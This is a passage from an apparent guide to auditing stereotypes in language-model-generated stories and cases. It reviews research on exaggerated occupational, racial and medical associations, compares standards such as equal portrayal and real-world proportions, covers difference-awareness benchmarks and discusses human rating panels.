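Some exaggeration follows a pattern that researchers first described in people. In *Stereotypes* (2016), Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues propose that when people think about a group, they think of the traits that distinguish it from other groups, even if most members don't have them. For example, people think of Florida's residents as elderly because Florida differs most from the rest of the United States in its share of people over 65, although that share was only about 17%. People also think of the Irish as red-haired, although only about 10% are. Such beliefs contain a "kernel of truth" because they exaggerate a real difference.

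The theory measures how well a trait *t* distinguishes group G from a comparison group by dividing the trait's share in G by its share in the comparison group:

R(t) = P(t | G) ÷ P(t | comparison group)

In one version of the theory, people multiply the true share of each trait by R(t) raised to a power θ. They then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%:

believed share of t in G = P(t | G) × R(t)^θ ÷ Σ P(s | G) × R(s)^θ

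The sum covers every alternative *s*, including *t*. The exponent θ sets the strength of the distortion, and when θ is zero, people believe the true share.

In the example of a trait that 10% of group A and 5% of group B have, there are only two alternatives, having the trait and not having it. With θ at 1, the calculation for group A is:

- With the trait: 0.10 × (0.10 ÷ 0.05) = 0.200
- Without the trait: 0.90 × (0.90 ÷ 0.95) = 0.853
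- Believed share with the trait: 0.200 ÷ (0.200 + 0.853) = 19%

People would therefore believe that 19% of group A has the trait, instead of 10%. An exponent of about 1.8 would produce the 30% in Model 1's stories. The same calculation lowers the believed share in group B from 5% to 2.4%, because lacking the trait distinguishes B from A. Model 1 leaves group B at 5%, so it doesn't quite fit the theory.

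Bordalo and colleagues add that people are not just confusing the share of Irish people who have red hair with the share of red-haired people who are Irish. The second share is small because Ireland's population is small, so anyone who confused the two would underestimate how many Irish people have red hair.

The theory also predicts that beliefs about a group depend on which group it is compared with. To test this, Bordalo and colleagues briefly showed 301 participants 25 cartoon girls, 13 in purple shirts and 12 in green, beside 25 cartoon boys. When the boys wore the same mix of colours, 35% of participants' guesses wrongly named the rarer colour as a group's most common one. When the boys wore blue instead of green, so that only girls wore green, the figure rose to 46%. Results varied across the researchers' other experiments, but the combined data showed a significant effect.

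An audit needs to use the same comparison group for the statistics and the stories. If it compares stories about Buddhists with stories about Christians, Jews and Muslims, the official figure for "everyone else" is the wrong reference, because in many countries that group consists largely of people with no religion.

The theory cannot explain an association that has no real difference behind it, or one that reverses a real difference. If two groups have a trait equally often, R is 1 and the believed share stays accurate, whatever the exponent.

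### A test on political stereotypes

The theory is easy to test in politics because surveys record both what party supporters think and what other people believe they think. Bordalo and colleagues used American survey data to compare real and believed differences between liberals and conservatives in 111 cases, and found that people overestimated the difference in 109.

In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with six language models. They used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, on topics such as whether the government should provide health insurance. Most answers used a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers asked each model to place the Democratic and Republican parties on the scale, then compared its answers with the positions that the parties'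 supporters had chosen for themselves. They did the same with a moral values questionnaire that 919 people had filled in.

They measured exaggeration with a number γ, defined by

predicted Republican average = real Republican average + γ × (real Republican average − real Democratic average)

A γ of zero means no exaggeration. If Republicans actually averaged 4.5 and Democrats 3.5, the prediction for Republicans would be 4.94 with a γ of 0.44 and 6.16 with a γ of 1.66.

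| | γ on political issues | γ on moral values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | −0.33 |
| Human respondents | 0.44 | no data |

On average, all six models exaggerated more than people did on political issues, but the results varied widely. Llama 3 8B's standard deviation was 2.19, almost four times its average, so the ranking of the models means little. Exaggeration was generally weaker on moral values, where Llama 3 8B's average was negative.

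One weakness is that the question was about where the *party* stands, but the answers were compared with what its supporters want. Party leaders may be further apart than their voters, which would make part of the apparent exaggeration accurate. But the human respondents answered the same question, so this doesn't easily explain why the models' averages were higher than theirs.

Jeoung and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect by first warning the models about this tendency in human judgement. On the political issues, the warning lowered a separate index of exaggeration from about 115 to 27 for GPT-4 but raised it from 11 to 17 for Llama 3 8B. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and they answered survey questions instead of writing stories. The results make the theory a plausible explanation for exaggeration in stories, but an auditor would still have to test whether it applies.

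### Women and men at work

Jobs suit this kind of comparison because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the share of women in many occupations every year. Older language models tended to portray workers as men. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that when GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, wrote stories about people in various occupations, 82% of the main characters were men.

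The ten newer models in the same research showed the opposite skew, toward women. Each wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. In the median occupation, men are 47% of real workers but were less than 20% of each model's characters.

The order of the occupations had changed much less. Chen and colleagues ranked them from most female to most male and compared the ranking with the labour statistics and with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. For all ten models, the ranking was closer to the ratings than to the statistics, though sometimes only slightly. GPT-4o's tau was 0.57 with the ratings and 0.54 with the statistics, and Gemma 2 27B's was 0.72 and 0.62.

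Chen and colleagues suspected that the extra women came from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) could test this more directly in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* because the developer of OLMo 3 publishes the model after each stage of training. They asked four versions of the 7B model to write about people in 15 occupations, without specifying a gender, and compared 9,600 stories with US figures for 2025.

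Each training stage made female characters more likely. The odds of a female character (the number of women divided by the number of men) were 2.31 times the raw model's odds after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferred answers, and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. After the last stage, women made up a larger share of the stories' characters than of the real workforce in all but the most male-dominated jobs.

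Multiplying the odds changes a share near 50% much more than a share near zero, which helps explain why carpenters and mechanics stayed male. If a raw model makes half of its doctors women, multiplying the odds by 3.14 raises the share to 76%. If it makes 1% of its carpenters women, the share rises only to 3%. A correction that seems general can therefore reverse the majority in a mixed occupation but barely affect the strongest stereotypes.

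The reason for the shift is still unclear. In the example answers used for training, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were about men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither fact can explain the shift. They chose the occupations partly from early tests of the raw model and warn that this may have favoured jobs with a female skew, although nearly all of the 84 candidate occupations had that skew.

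A model can thus overrepresent women overall and still exaggerate how much their share differs between jobs. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) separates these two effects with a regression. It estimates how far a group's share shifts up or down in a typical occupation, and whether the gap between model and reality widens as occupations become more segregated. The paper applies this regression to more than 1.5 million short character profiles generated by GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium, covering 41 occupations.

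The models often gave every worker in an occupation the same gender. DeepSeek and Mistral did this for the typical occupation. If a model correctly identifies the more common gender in an occupation but always picks it, a job that is 55% female will appear 100% female in the model's text.

The models also reversed the real majority gender in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, and 20 of these reversals were towards women. Women are 23% of US chefs, but all four models made most of their chefs women. Gemini made 85% of its software developers and 78% of its engineers women, compared with real shares of 20% and 15%.

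The summary figures for women are less clear. The text reports that women were modestly overrepresented on average. But in the regression for all four models together, women are 6.1 percentage points below their real share in a typical occupation, even though they are well above it in three of the four separate regressions. The results for individual occupations are safer to rely on than either summary.

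The distortions were larger for race. Averaged across occupations and models, White workers were 31 percentage points below their real share and Black workers 9 points below, while Hispanic workers were 17 points above and Asian workers 12 points above. The 9-point loss may be more severe than the 31-point loss, because it removes three quarters of a group that makes up 12% of an occupation, whereas losing 31 points removes about two fifths of a group that makes up 75%. Black workers almost disappeared from many occupations, a pattern that an auditor would not expect from the kernel-of-truth theory.

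The models mostly understated the real difference in pay between men and women. Across the 25 occupations with separate official earnings for each, the median gap in those figures was $7,592 a year in men's favour. For three of the four models, the median gap was zero.

Such results depend on how the prompt requests the characters. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) asked for 24 stories at once about workers in the same field, each with an ethnicity and a gender. Women made up 51.5% of the characters, a far smaller share than in most single-story results. In a batch, the model can balance each new character against the previous ones. Auditors should use the kind of request that matters for the application and avoid comparing factors from single stories with factors from batches.

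### Patients in invented medical cases

Doctors and teachers may use language models to write practice cases, and if a model always pairs a disease with the same kind of patient, students could learn to overlook it in others. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 for this pattern in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*. When they asked for cases of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 97% of the patients were Black and 81% were Black women, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2024).

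Black Americans get sarcoidosis more often than White Americans, but a higher risk doesn't mean that nearly all patients are Black. Suppose a group makes up 13% of a population and its members are three times as likely as others to get a disease. They would be only 31% of the patients (0.13 × 3 ÷ (0.13 × 3 + 0.87)). When prompts name the disease, the auditor measures the share of patients in the generated text who belong to the group, and must compare it with that 31%, not with the threefold risk.

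The problem persists in more recent models. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The models wrote 36,000 cases of 18 conditions, and every prompt specified a patient in the United States. In the median condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high for o3-mini and 31 points too high for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4's figure in the original research was 15 points, although the prompts were not identical.

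At least one racial group was more than 20 percentage points away from its real share in 14 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1. Both models also tended to exaggerate the share of whichever gender was the majority among real patients. Unlike the stories about jobs, these cases had too few women, with a median shortfall of 27 points for o3-mini and 23 for DeepSeek-R1. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model that overrepresents women in one kind of text does so in others.

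Docking and colleagues also read DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for 20 of the cases. The reasoning contained statements that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, but no figures. This suggests the model was choosing the most typical patient for each case instead of drawing patients in realistic proportions. The researchers propose testing prompts that include an instruction to use realistic proportions or the cases already written.

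Generated text about heart disease shows a similar exaggeration. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* reports that men made up 90% of the heart failure patients GPT-4 generated, compared with about half of real patients. The kernel-of-truth theory can't explain this result, because there is almost no real difference to exaggerate. GPT-4o did somewhat better. It overrepresented men in 11 of the 15 conditions, compared with 14 for GPT-4, and overrepresented women in the other four.

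*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found a similar bias towards men in Chinese models. Men made up 79.2% of one model's patients with high blood pressure but 42.4% of real patients in China. The research on heart disease used a real-world figure of about 49% for high blood pressure. A model whose patients were 49% male would look accurate by the second figure but slightly biased towards men by the first.

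### When the figures are missing or misleading

Many of the associations on an auditor's list have no official figure. Women in BADF's two-character stories are often nervous, for example, but no agency records how many women are nervous at a blood bank. Surveys do measure anxiety, but they usually ask about symptoms over several weeks rather than a passing feeling like those in the stories. The auditor should mark such entries "no figure available" and leave them for human judges, because a missing statistic isn't evidence for or against an association.

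Human writing can serve as a second reference. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* compared its characters' occupations with both employment figures and word counts from Google Books. An auditor could count how often human authors describe women as nervous. This would show whether the model exaggerates an association in the fiction it learned from, but not whether the association is true.

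Statistics are also unavailable for some groups. The Bureau of Labor Statistics withholds earnings for groups with fewer than 50,000 full-time workers, so the pay comparison covered only 25 of the 41 occupations. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* could not compare hepatitis B patients by income because China had no national estimate. The US census does not ask about religion, so an auditor who wants to know how many Jewish Americans work in finance has to rely on private surveys, which may include few Jewish respondents.

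If the share of women in a profession has risen quickly, a model trained on decades of text may match the share from 20 years ago and appear wrong against the current one. Comparing its stories with both figures would show whether the model exaggerates or is out of date. The auditor should also check when each story takes place, since a story set in 1950 should be compared with figures from around 1950.

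The categories in an audit often don't match those in the real-world figures. Gadhia and colleagues had to compare "scientist" with a broad official category that includes the life, physical and social sciences. The statistics that Chen and colleagues used combine writers and authors, while the ratings of masculinity treat them separately. This may partly explain why the models' rankings agreed less with the statistics. The field that StereoTales assigns to Jewish characters combines business, finance and law, so a figure for finance alone would be too low.

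Ethnic categories are even harder to compare. Dimgba and colleagues counted characters of Middle Eastern origin as Asian and set aside a Jewish character as having a vague ethnicity. In the US labour statistics, a person can belong to more than one racial or ethnic category, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. Fewer than 1% of the profiles studied by van der Linden and colleagues had more than one category, so part of each group's shortfall may reflect missing multiracial characters. An auditor can reduce these problems by merging categories until the same ones fit both sources, though this loses some detail.

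Even a precise, recent figure can be the result of discrimination. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) discusses institutional discrimination, in which laws or an organisation's rules treat groups differently even if nobody involved is prejudiced. If such rules keep women out of a trade, official figures will correctly show a low share of women. Comparing a model's text with those figures still measures how closely the two match, but it doesn't establish whether the model ought to reproduce them.

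Biased recording makes the real-world figure itself wrong. Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, point out that police officers who stereotype a minority as criminal are more likely to observe and record its crimes. Suppose 4% of people in each of two groups commit an offence, and the police record half of the offenders in the first group but a quarter in the second. The official rates would be 2% and 1%. A model that portrayed characters from the first group as offenders twice as often as those from the second would have an exaggeration factor of 1, although both groups offend at the same rate.

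Medical records can understate how common a disease is in women if doctors are slower to diagnose it in them. The auditor should therefore find out who collected the figure and how, and look for a second source that doesn't depend on the same people's judgement. For crime, this might be a survey of victims instead of arrest counts. For disease, it might be a study that tests a random sample of the population, including people who have never seen a doctor about their symptoms.

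## Deciding whether an accurate association still counts as bias

When the auditor compares the model's figures with official ones, some associations will match. For example, women do more administrative work than men in many countries, so a model that gives the women in its stories more administrative jobs may only be copying a real difference. Whether that is a fault depends on what the stories ought to look like. The auditor has to choose that standard, because statistics can't determine it.

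### Four standards, one association

An audit can hold stories to at least four standards:

- *Equal portrayal*: the trait is equally common in every group's stories.
- *Real-world proportions*: the trait is about as common in each group's stories as in the real group.
- *No exaggeration*: the gap between groups is no larger in the stories than in the real population, though it may be smaller.
- *No harmful pattern*: the stories don't link a group with a trait if people judge the link harmful, however accurate it is.

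The link between women and administrative work is a good test case because the British raters in StereoTales considered it both realistic and harmful. Le Jeune and colleagues found it in three of the 23 models they tested. Its mean harm rating was 3.88 out of 5.

Suppose that 15% of working women and 5% of working men do administrative work in the country where the stories take place. The table applies the standards to five invented models.

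| | Women in administrative work | Men in administrative work | Equal portrayal | Real-world proportions | No exaggeration | No harmful pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15% | 5% | fails | passes | passes | fails |
| Model B | 10% | 10% | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Model C | 30% | 5% | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Model D | 6% | 4% | fails | fails | passes | fails |
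| Model E | 5% | 15% | fails | fails | passes | passes |

No model could pass all four standards, because equal portrayal and real-world proportions conflict whenever the real rates differ. Model A matches the real proportions exactly but still fails two standards. Model E reverses the real proportions, yet it passes "no exaggeration" because it doesn't widen the real gap, and it passes "no harmful pattern" unless raters also object to linking men with office work. An auditor who relies on either of these standards should check for reversals separately.

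For this association, equal portrayal and "no harmful pattern" lead to nearly the same verdicts. They differ on harmless associations such as "senior" with "retired". Under equal portrayal, a model's 70-year-old characters could be retired no more often than its 30-year-olds, which would be absurd. "No harmful pattern" avoids this problem but creates another, because the raters gave the link between low income and basic education almost the same harm rating as the one between women and administrative work. To remove the link between income and education, a developer would have to make poor characters as well educated as rich ones, and the stories would then leave out one of the main facts about poverty.

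The published finding is only that the association had a lift of at least 2, which isn't enough to place the three real models in this table. If women, men and non-binary people each get a third of the stories, women in the stories do administrative work at least four times as often as the average of the other two groups. The models therefore fail equal portrayal, but the lift doesn't show how women compare with men alone, so it's unclear whether the models exaggerate the real gap.

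The finding doesn't clear the other 20 models either. If non-binary characters had the same rate as men, Model A's lift would be 1.8 and Model C's would be 2.25, so an audit with a minimum lift of 2 would list C and miss A. The minimum lift would act as a rough version of "no exaggeration", although nobody chose it for that purpose.

The verdicts also depend on what the prompt specifies. When the prompts gave the character an administrative job and left the gender open, models over-produced women in all ten languages. If equal numbers of women and men work, the figures above imply that women make up 75% of real administrative workers. Matching real-world proportions would require a quarter of these characters to be men, and equal portrayal would require about half. A model that made all of them women would fail both standards, even though each story would be plausible on its own.

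### Accuracy as a defence

People who defend accurate associations usually appeal to truthfulness. If a model's stories give women and men the same jobs, a reader who learned about work from those stories wouldn't know that women do most of the clerical work. Removing the difference can hide an injustice along with the stereotype, and it requires a developer to decide which true patterns readers shouldn't see.

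The social psychologist Lee Jussim has reviewed studies that compare people's beliefs about groups with census data, test results and other records. In many of them, especially those on race and gender in North America, the beliefs followed the real differences fairly closely. Jussim concludes that psychologists were wrong to make inaccuracy part of the definition of a stereotype. If he is right, an auditor can't dismiss an association as false just because it resembles a familiar stereotype.

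This research supports a model accused of bias less than it might seem. Many of the studies measure accuracy by correlation, which can be high even if every estimate is far too large. Someone who estimates three shares at 30%, 60% and 90%, when the true values are 10%, 20% and 30%, has tripled every figure but still has a perfect correlation. Jussim also uses a measure that counts a belief as accurate if it is within ten percentage points of the truth. That margin is generous for uncommon traits, since someone who thinks 14% of men do administrative work, when 5% do, would count as accurate.

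The results also vary by topic. People's beliefs about national character have matched the evidence much less well, and people tend to exaggerate the differences between political parties. The studies concern what people believe, so they can't show that a particular model's stories are accurate.

Jussim answers the worry that accurate stereotypes lead to unfair treatment by arguing that when people know something specific about a person, they judge mostly by that and rely little on the stereotype. This may be true of people, but it doesn't apply to generated stories. A model inventing a character from the prompt "a woman" has no specific information to use, so its general associations with women can determine much of what it adds.

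### Where accurate generalisations go wrong

An association can be accurate for a group even if most of its members don't fit it. In the example, 85% of working women don't do administrative work. A story about a fictional secretary misjudges nobody, but people also ask models to write about people they know. If someone requests a birthday story about a colleague called Emily without mentioning her job, and the model makes her a receptionist, an accurate statistic has led to a wrong and possibly insulting guess.

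The philosopher Jessie Munton argued in 2019 that someone can believe an accurate statistic and still be mistaken about where it applies. For example, a person who knows that women do most of the clerical work in Britain today may wrongly expect the same in other countries and periods, or treat the pattern as a permanent fact about women when it depends on schooling, pay and childcare, all of which can change.

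Models can extend a statistic in the same way. If a model gives women clerical jobs at the same rate in Lagos, in Lyon and on a space station in 2300, that rate can't be accurate everywhere. The link between women and clerical work appears in all ten StereoTales languages, which is a reason to check for this, but it is weak evidence by itself because women do much of the clerical work in many countries.

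Defenders of accuracy can accept Munton's argument and ask the auditor to check the pattern in each setting against figures for that setting. But if a story names no place or period, there is no particular population against which to judge the pattern's accuracy.

A third objection is that a model can repeat the same association many times. A novelist who writes about a female secretary adds one character to a varied literature, but a popular model may produce millions of stories, and its associations are likely to resemble those of competing models. In the data of Le Jeune and colleagues, between a fifth and a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, so switching to another provider often wouldn't help. Repetition could also help keep an accurate association accurate, because girls who read mostly about women in support roles may be less likely to consider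 other work. Generated text may also enter the training data of later models, which could then reproduce today's proportions after the real ones have changed.

Much of this is still conjecture, since neither Le Jeune and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues measured what readers believed or did after reading the stories. A story that matches what readers already see in real workplaces may have little further effect on them. That argument is less convincing for young children, who have seen few workplaces, and for stories about groups that most readers rarely meet.

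Showing that a pattern is accurate therefore answers the complaint that it is false but does little to answer the complaint that it does harm. Accuracy still affects what a developer should do. A developer can correct a false pattern without hiding anything about the world, but correcting a true one hides something real, so the developer needs a reason to think the pattern's harm is worse than that omission.

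### What accuracy means for fiction

In a generated story, "Emily worked as a secretary" makes no claim about a real Emily or about women in general. Fiction doesn't have to match official statistics, so a developer can't fully defend a cast of female secretaries by citing employment figures. For the same reason, it isn't a factual error for a model to make most of its fictional engineers women.

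Readers learn from fiction, especially about places and jobs they don't know, and they expect a realistic story to get some things right. An auditor can reasonably compare proportions across a large set of stories with those in the real world, as long as the concern is what readers may come to believe, not whether any individual story is untrue.

The wording of the prompt affects how much realism a reader can expect. Pan and colleagues asked for stories set "in a real-world situation", while Le Jeune and colleagues asked for a compelling narrative from a creative writer. A mismatch with employment figures is a more natural complaint about the first set of stories, because they were supposed to be realistic.

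Invented patients, customer profiles and simulated survey respondents have names and life stories, like characters in fiction, but people use them as a sample of a population. Real-world proportions are therefore the obvious standard for them, and calling the text "only a story" does not excuse departing from those proportions.

### The cost of treating every group alike

Equal portrayal is the easiest standard to test, since the auditor only has to change the group and compare the results. But a developer who aims for it everywhere may erase differences that ought to be there. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of German soldiers from the Second World War that included Black and Asian people. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people and hadn't allowed for requests where that made no sense. The company apologised and suspended Gemini's ability to generate images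 of people. The large surplus of female software developers in some models' text could be a milder form of overcorrection, although its cause is still unclear.

Wang and colleagues begin with the Gemini episode. They argue that research on fairness has too often treated any difference between groups as unfair. They use the term *difference awareness* for a model's ability to treat groups differently when it should, and they distinguish three kinds of test:

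- *Descriptive* tests ask about the world as it is, such as which of two countries had a higher percentage of Christians in 2010.
- *Normative* tests ask for a judgement that depends on values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.
- *Correlation* tests leave open whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. An example is comparing how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as".

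Audits of stories are correlation tests. A request for a story about a woman at a bank doesn't specify whether the user wants a typical bank or an ideal one, and the four standards give different verdicts because they fill this gap differently. Wang and colleagues chose not to build correlation tests because they consider them useful for finding possible problems but too underspecified to measure difference awareness. For creative writing, they recommend involving the user. Their example is offering both "he" and "she" when translating a Turkish sentence that doesn't reveal a doctor's gender. A story-writing tool could similarly ask what kind of character the user wants.

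They also reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models. In 32 of them, the ideal model would ignore differences between groups. More than half were correlation tests. Only three both specified their aim fully and required the model to recognise a difference.

### Measuring difference awareness

Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The four descriptive ones cover religion, occupations, American law and asylum claims. The four normative ones cover harmful assumptions, offensive phrases, affirmative action and cultural appropriation. In each benchmark, the right answer singles out one group in half of the questions and treats both groups alike in the other half.

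In one legal question, a clothing store bans employees from wearing anything on their heads, and the options for what the store might refuse to allow are a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. The answer is the baseball cap, because American employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. A model that treated the two items alike would get the law wrong.

The researchers use two measures:

DiffAware = correct answers where the groups differ ÷ all questions where the groups differ

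CtxtAware = correct answers where the groups differ ÷ (those correct answers + answers that single out a group where the groups should be treated alike)

Suppose a model correctly answers 600 of the 1,000 questions where the groups differ, and wrongly singles out a group on 200 of the 1,000 where they don't. Its DiffAware is 600 ÷ 1,000, or 0.6, and its CtxtAware is 600 ÷ (600 + 200), or 0.75. Random guessing would give about a third on both. The two measures are useful only together. A model that singled out a group in every answer, and always chose the right one where the groups differed, would have a perfect DiffAware but a CtxtAware of only 0.5.

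Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on the older fairness benchmarks but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. Models with better general knowledge had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores.

The researchers then gave three of the larger models the kind of instructions developers use to reduce bias, such as a request to avoid stereotypes. These lowered DiffAware in nearly every case, including on factual questions. A model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither women nor men were. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

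Low scores on the descriptive benchmarks are fairly clear failures, but low scores on the normative benchmarks are harder to interpret. One normative benchmark includes questions about whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or White Americans into an occupation. The answers it scores as correct are based on the view that groups underrepresented in desirable jobs should get extra help. An answer of "neither" may reflect a different view of fairness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject some of these values, and advise against averaging scores across the benchmarks.

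### Missing ability or a default rule

A model with a low DiffAware score may be unable to recognise when a difference matters, or it may be able to but fall back on a simple rule of equal treatment. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*. They call it *fairness heuristic substitution*, after the psychological finding that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one instead.

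To test this, they split each question into two steps. The model first reads two principles of justice from the philosopher John Rawls and chooses a one-word label, "liberty" if the groups should get equal treatment or "difference" if group membership matters. It then answers the question. They tried this on ten models and the four normative benchmarks, comparing it with asking directly, asking the model to reconsider, providing only the principles, and providing two solved examples from the same benchmark. The two-step method had the highest DiffAware in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

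The table shows averages of the ten models' individual results. Overall accuracy includes the questions where the right answer is to treat the groups alike.

| Benchmark | DiffAware, asked directly | DiffAware, two steps | Overall accuracy, asked directly | Overall accuracy, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33% | 52% | 29% | 40% |
| Offensive phrases | 24% | 53% | 60% | 72% |
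| Affirmative action | 57% | 85% | 55% | 55% |
| Cultural appropriation | 43% | 54% | 65% | 64% |

The results for offensive phrases support the researchers' explanation, because both measures rose without any further training, but the results for affirmative action don't. The models recognised far more of the real differences in affirmative action, but their overall accuracy didn't change, so they must have made about as many new mistakes on questions where neither group needed help. They had mostly replaced one blanket rule with another, since in the first step eight of the ten models chose "difference" for more than 95% of the affirmative action questions, when the right share was 50%.

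Zhang and colleagues report this problem and a stranger one. Average DiffAware on harmful assumptions was 53% when they replaced the models' labels with the correct ones and 50% when they used the wrong ones. The improvement on that benchmark therefore can't come mainly from correctly identifying which principle applied.

They also looked for the default rule inside seven open models. They kept each question fixed, changed only the label, and recorded which artificial neurons changed their activity most. Disabling the 100 neurons per layer most associated with "difference" lowered accuracy on the matching questions by an average of 14 percentage points. The drop was 20 points for the equal-treatment neurons and less than 2 points for random neurons. When the models answered without labels, the equal-treatment neurons were more active than the "difference" neurons on over 70% of questions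 in six of the seven models.

This fits the idea of a default towards equal treatment. But the researchers disabled the neurons while the label was still in the prompt, so some of these neurons may only help the model read the label.

A low DiffAware score doesn't prove that a model can't differentiate between groups, since a different prompt can raise the score. The evidence that models know *when* a difference matters is much weaker. The experiments used multiple-choice questions about values, so they don't show whether the same default affects stories. If it does, equal portrayal would be a misleading standard, because a model could meet it by applying a blanket rule without considering context.

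### When a true experience narrows a character

One of the strongest racial associations Pan and colleagues found was between Black characters and "reflects on systemic racism", in stories about law and policy. Llama 3.2 3B wrote the stories, which had one character each and used nine settings, including a courthouse, a police station, a prison and a human rights organisation.

None of the four standards handles this case well. Equal portrayal would require White characters to reflect on systemic racism as often as Black ones, or no characters to do so. Real-world proportions and "no exaggeration" would require the auditor to know how often Black people think about racism in a courthouse, but surveys measure whether people have experienced discrimination. Under "no harmful pattern", thoughtful evaluators could disagree. One might welcome a character whose thoughts reflect what many Black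 people have lived through. Another might object that the model can't write about a Black man visiting a government office without making the story about his race.

Either judge could be right, depending on how often the theme of racism appears. The design implies about 540 stories per race in these settings. If the theme appears in 30 of the stories about Black characters, it is one experience among many, but if it appears in 400, it dominates how the model portrays them. The published list of the strongest associations gives no rates, so readers can't tell which is the case. The list does include "entrepreneur" and "determined" for Black characters in stories about economics, so the model's portrayal isn't limited to racism.

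Other results suggest that the theme extends beyond legal settings. The two-character stories linked Black characters in media settings with addressing racial tensions. When the prompts asked for negative experiences, "experiences racial scrutiny" became a leading association for Black characters in arts and leisure settings. The explicit racial labels in the prompts probably encourage the theme. An auditor should run the same settings with race implied only by a name, or mentioned as one detail among several, and see how much of the theme remains.

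The auditor should then read a sample of the stories and record whether racism is the whole plot or one part of the character's life. Counting these characters' other concerns, and comparing the count with that for White characters in the same settings, also helps. A Black lawyer who thinks about racism, a difficult client and her daughter's exam is a fuller character than one who thinks only about racism. If the portrayal is too narrow, the developer should aim for more variety. Banning the theme would repeat Google's mistake, because stories in which Black characters in prisons and police stations never think about racism would also misrepresent those places.

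### Choosing a standard

Some auditors' clients must follow an official standard. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), sets two principles for the language models the US federal government buys. *Truth-seeking* requires models to be truthful when users are "seeking factual information or analysis", to prioritise historical accuracy and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* requires models to be nonpartisan tools and forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgements, though it allows judgements that a user's prompt calls for.

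Agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models, according to a Department of Energy purchasing letter (2026). The memo also prompts them to make existing contracts comply (Government Executive, 2025). The Pentagon issued its own guidance for buyers in October 2026 (Harper, 2026).

A user who requests a story usually isn't asking for facts or analysis, so the truth-seeking principle doesn't seem to require fictional workers to match employment figures. It would clearly apply if a user asked what share of administrative workers are women. The neutrality principle is harder to apply, because critics could call either equal portrayal or real-world proportions an ideological choice.

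If there is no official standard, the auditor should consider what the text is for. Practice cases for medical students should follow real-world proportions. A publisher of stories for young children has good reason to avoid harmful patterns even when they are accurate, since the stories may shape what children think they can become.

For general fiction, "no exaggeration" is a sensible minimum. People who want equal portrayal and people who want accuracy disagree about Models A and B, but both would object to Model C, which doubles the real share of women in administrative work. The auditor should also check for reversals and report the rate for each group. The auditor should list accurate associations that people judge harmful separately, so that a client with a stricter standard can act on them.

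The auditor should write down the standard before looking at the results. Otherwise the auditor can easily excuse one association as accurate and condemn another as harmful, depending on which group they sympathise with. If a client wants to excuse the link between women and administrative work because it matches the figures, the same rule has to apply to an equally accurate link between men and prison.

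## Who judges: human panels and language models

An audit that uses the "no harmful pattern" standard needs judges to decide which associations are harmful. It also needs them for the many associations that official statistics don't cover. The judges can be people or language models, and Le Jeune and colleagues asked both the same questions about the 1,580 associations in StereoTales.

### How the British panel worked

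Le Jeune and colleagues recruited their 247 British raters through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Half were women, the average age was 43.5, and 54% worked full time. Each person rated 50 associations, so each association received about 7.9 ratings on average. Participants had to pass a short quiz on the instructions before starting, and attention checks appeared throughout the task.

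The participants read a one-sentence description of each association, without seeing the stories. One description, for example, said that low-income characters have a basic education more often than characters in other income groups. Participants rated the association's harm from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether it was realistic. The order of the two questions varied between participants.

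The median completion time was 15.6 minutes, or less than 19 seconds per association. That is enough time for a first reaction, but hardly enough to consider what one knows about literacy among farm workers.

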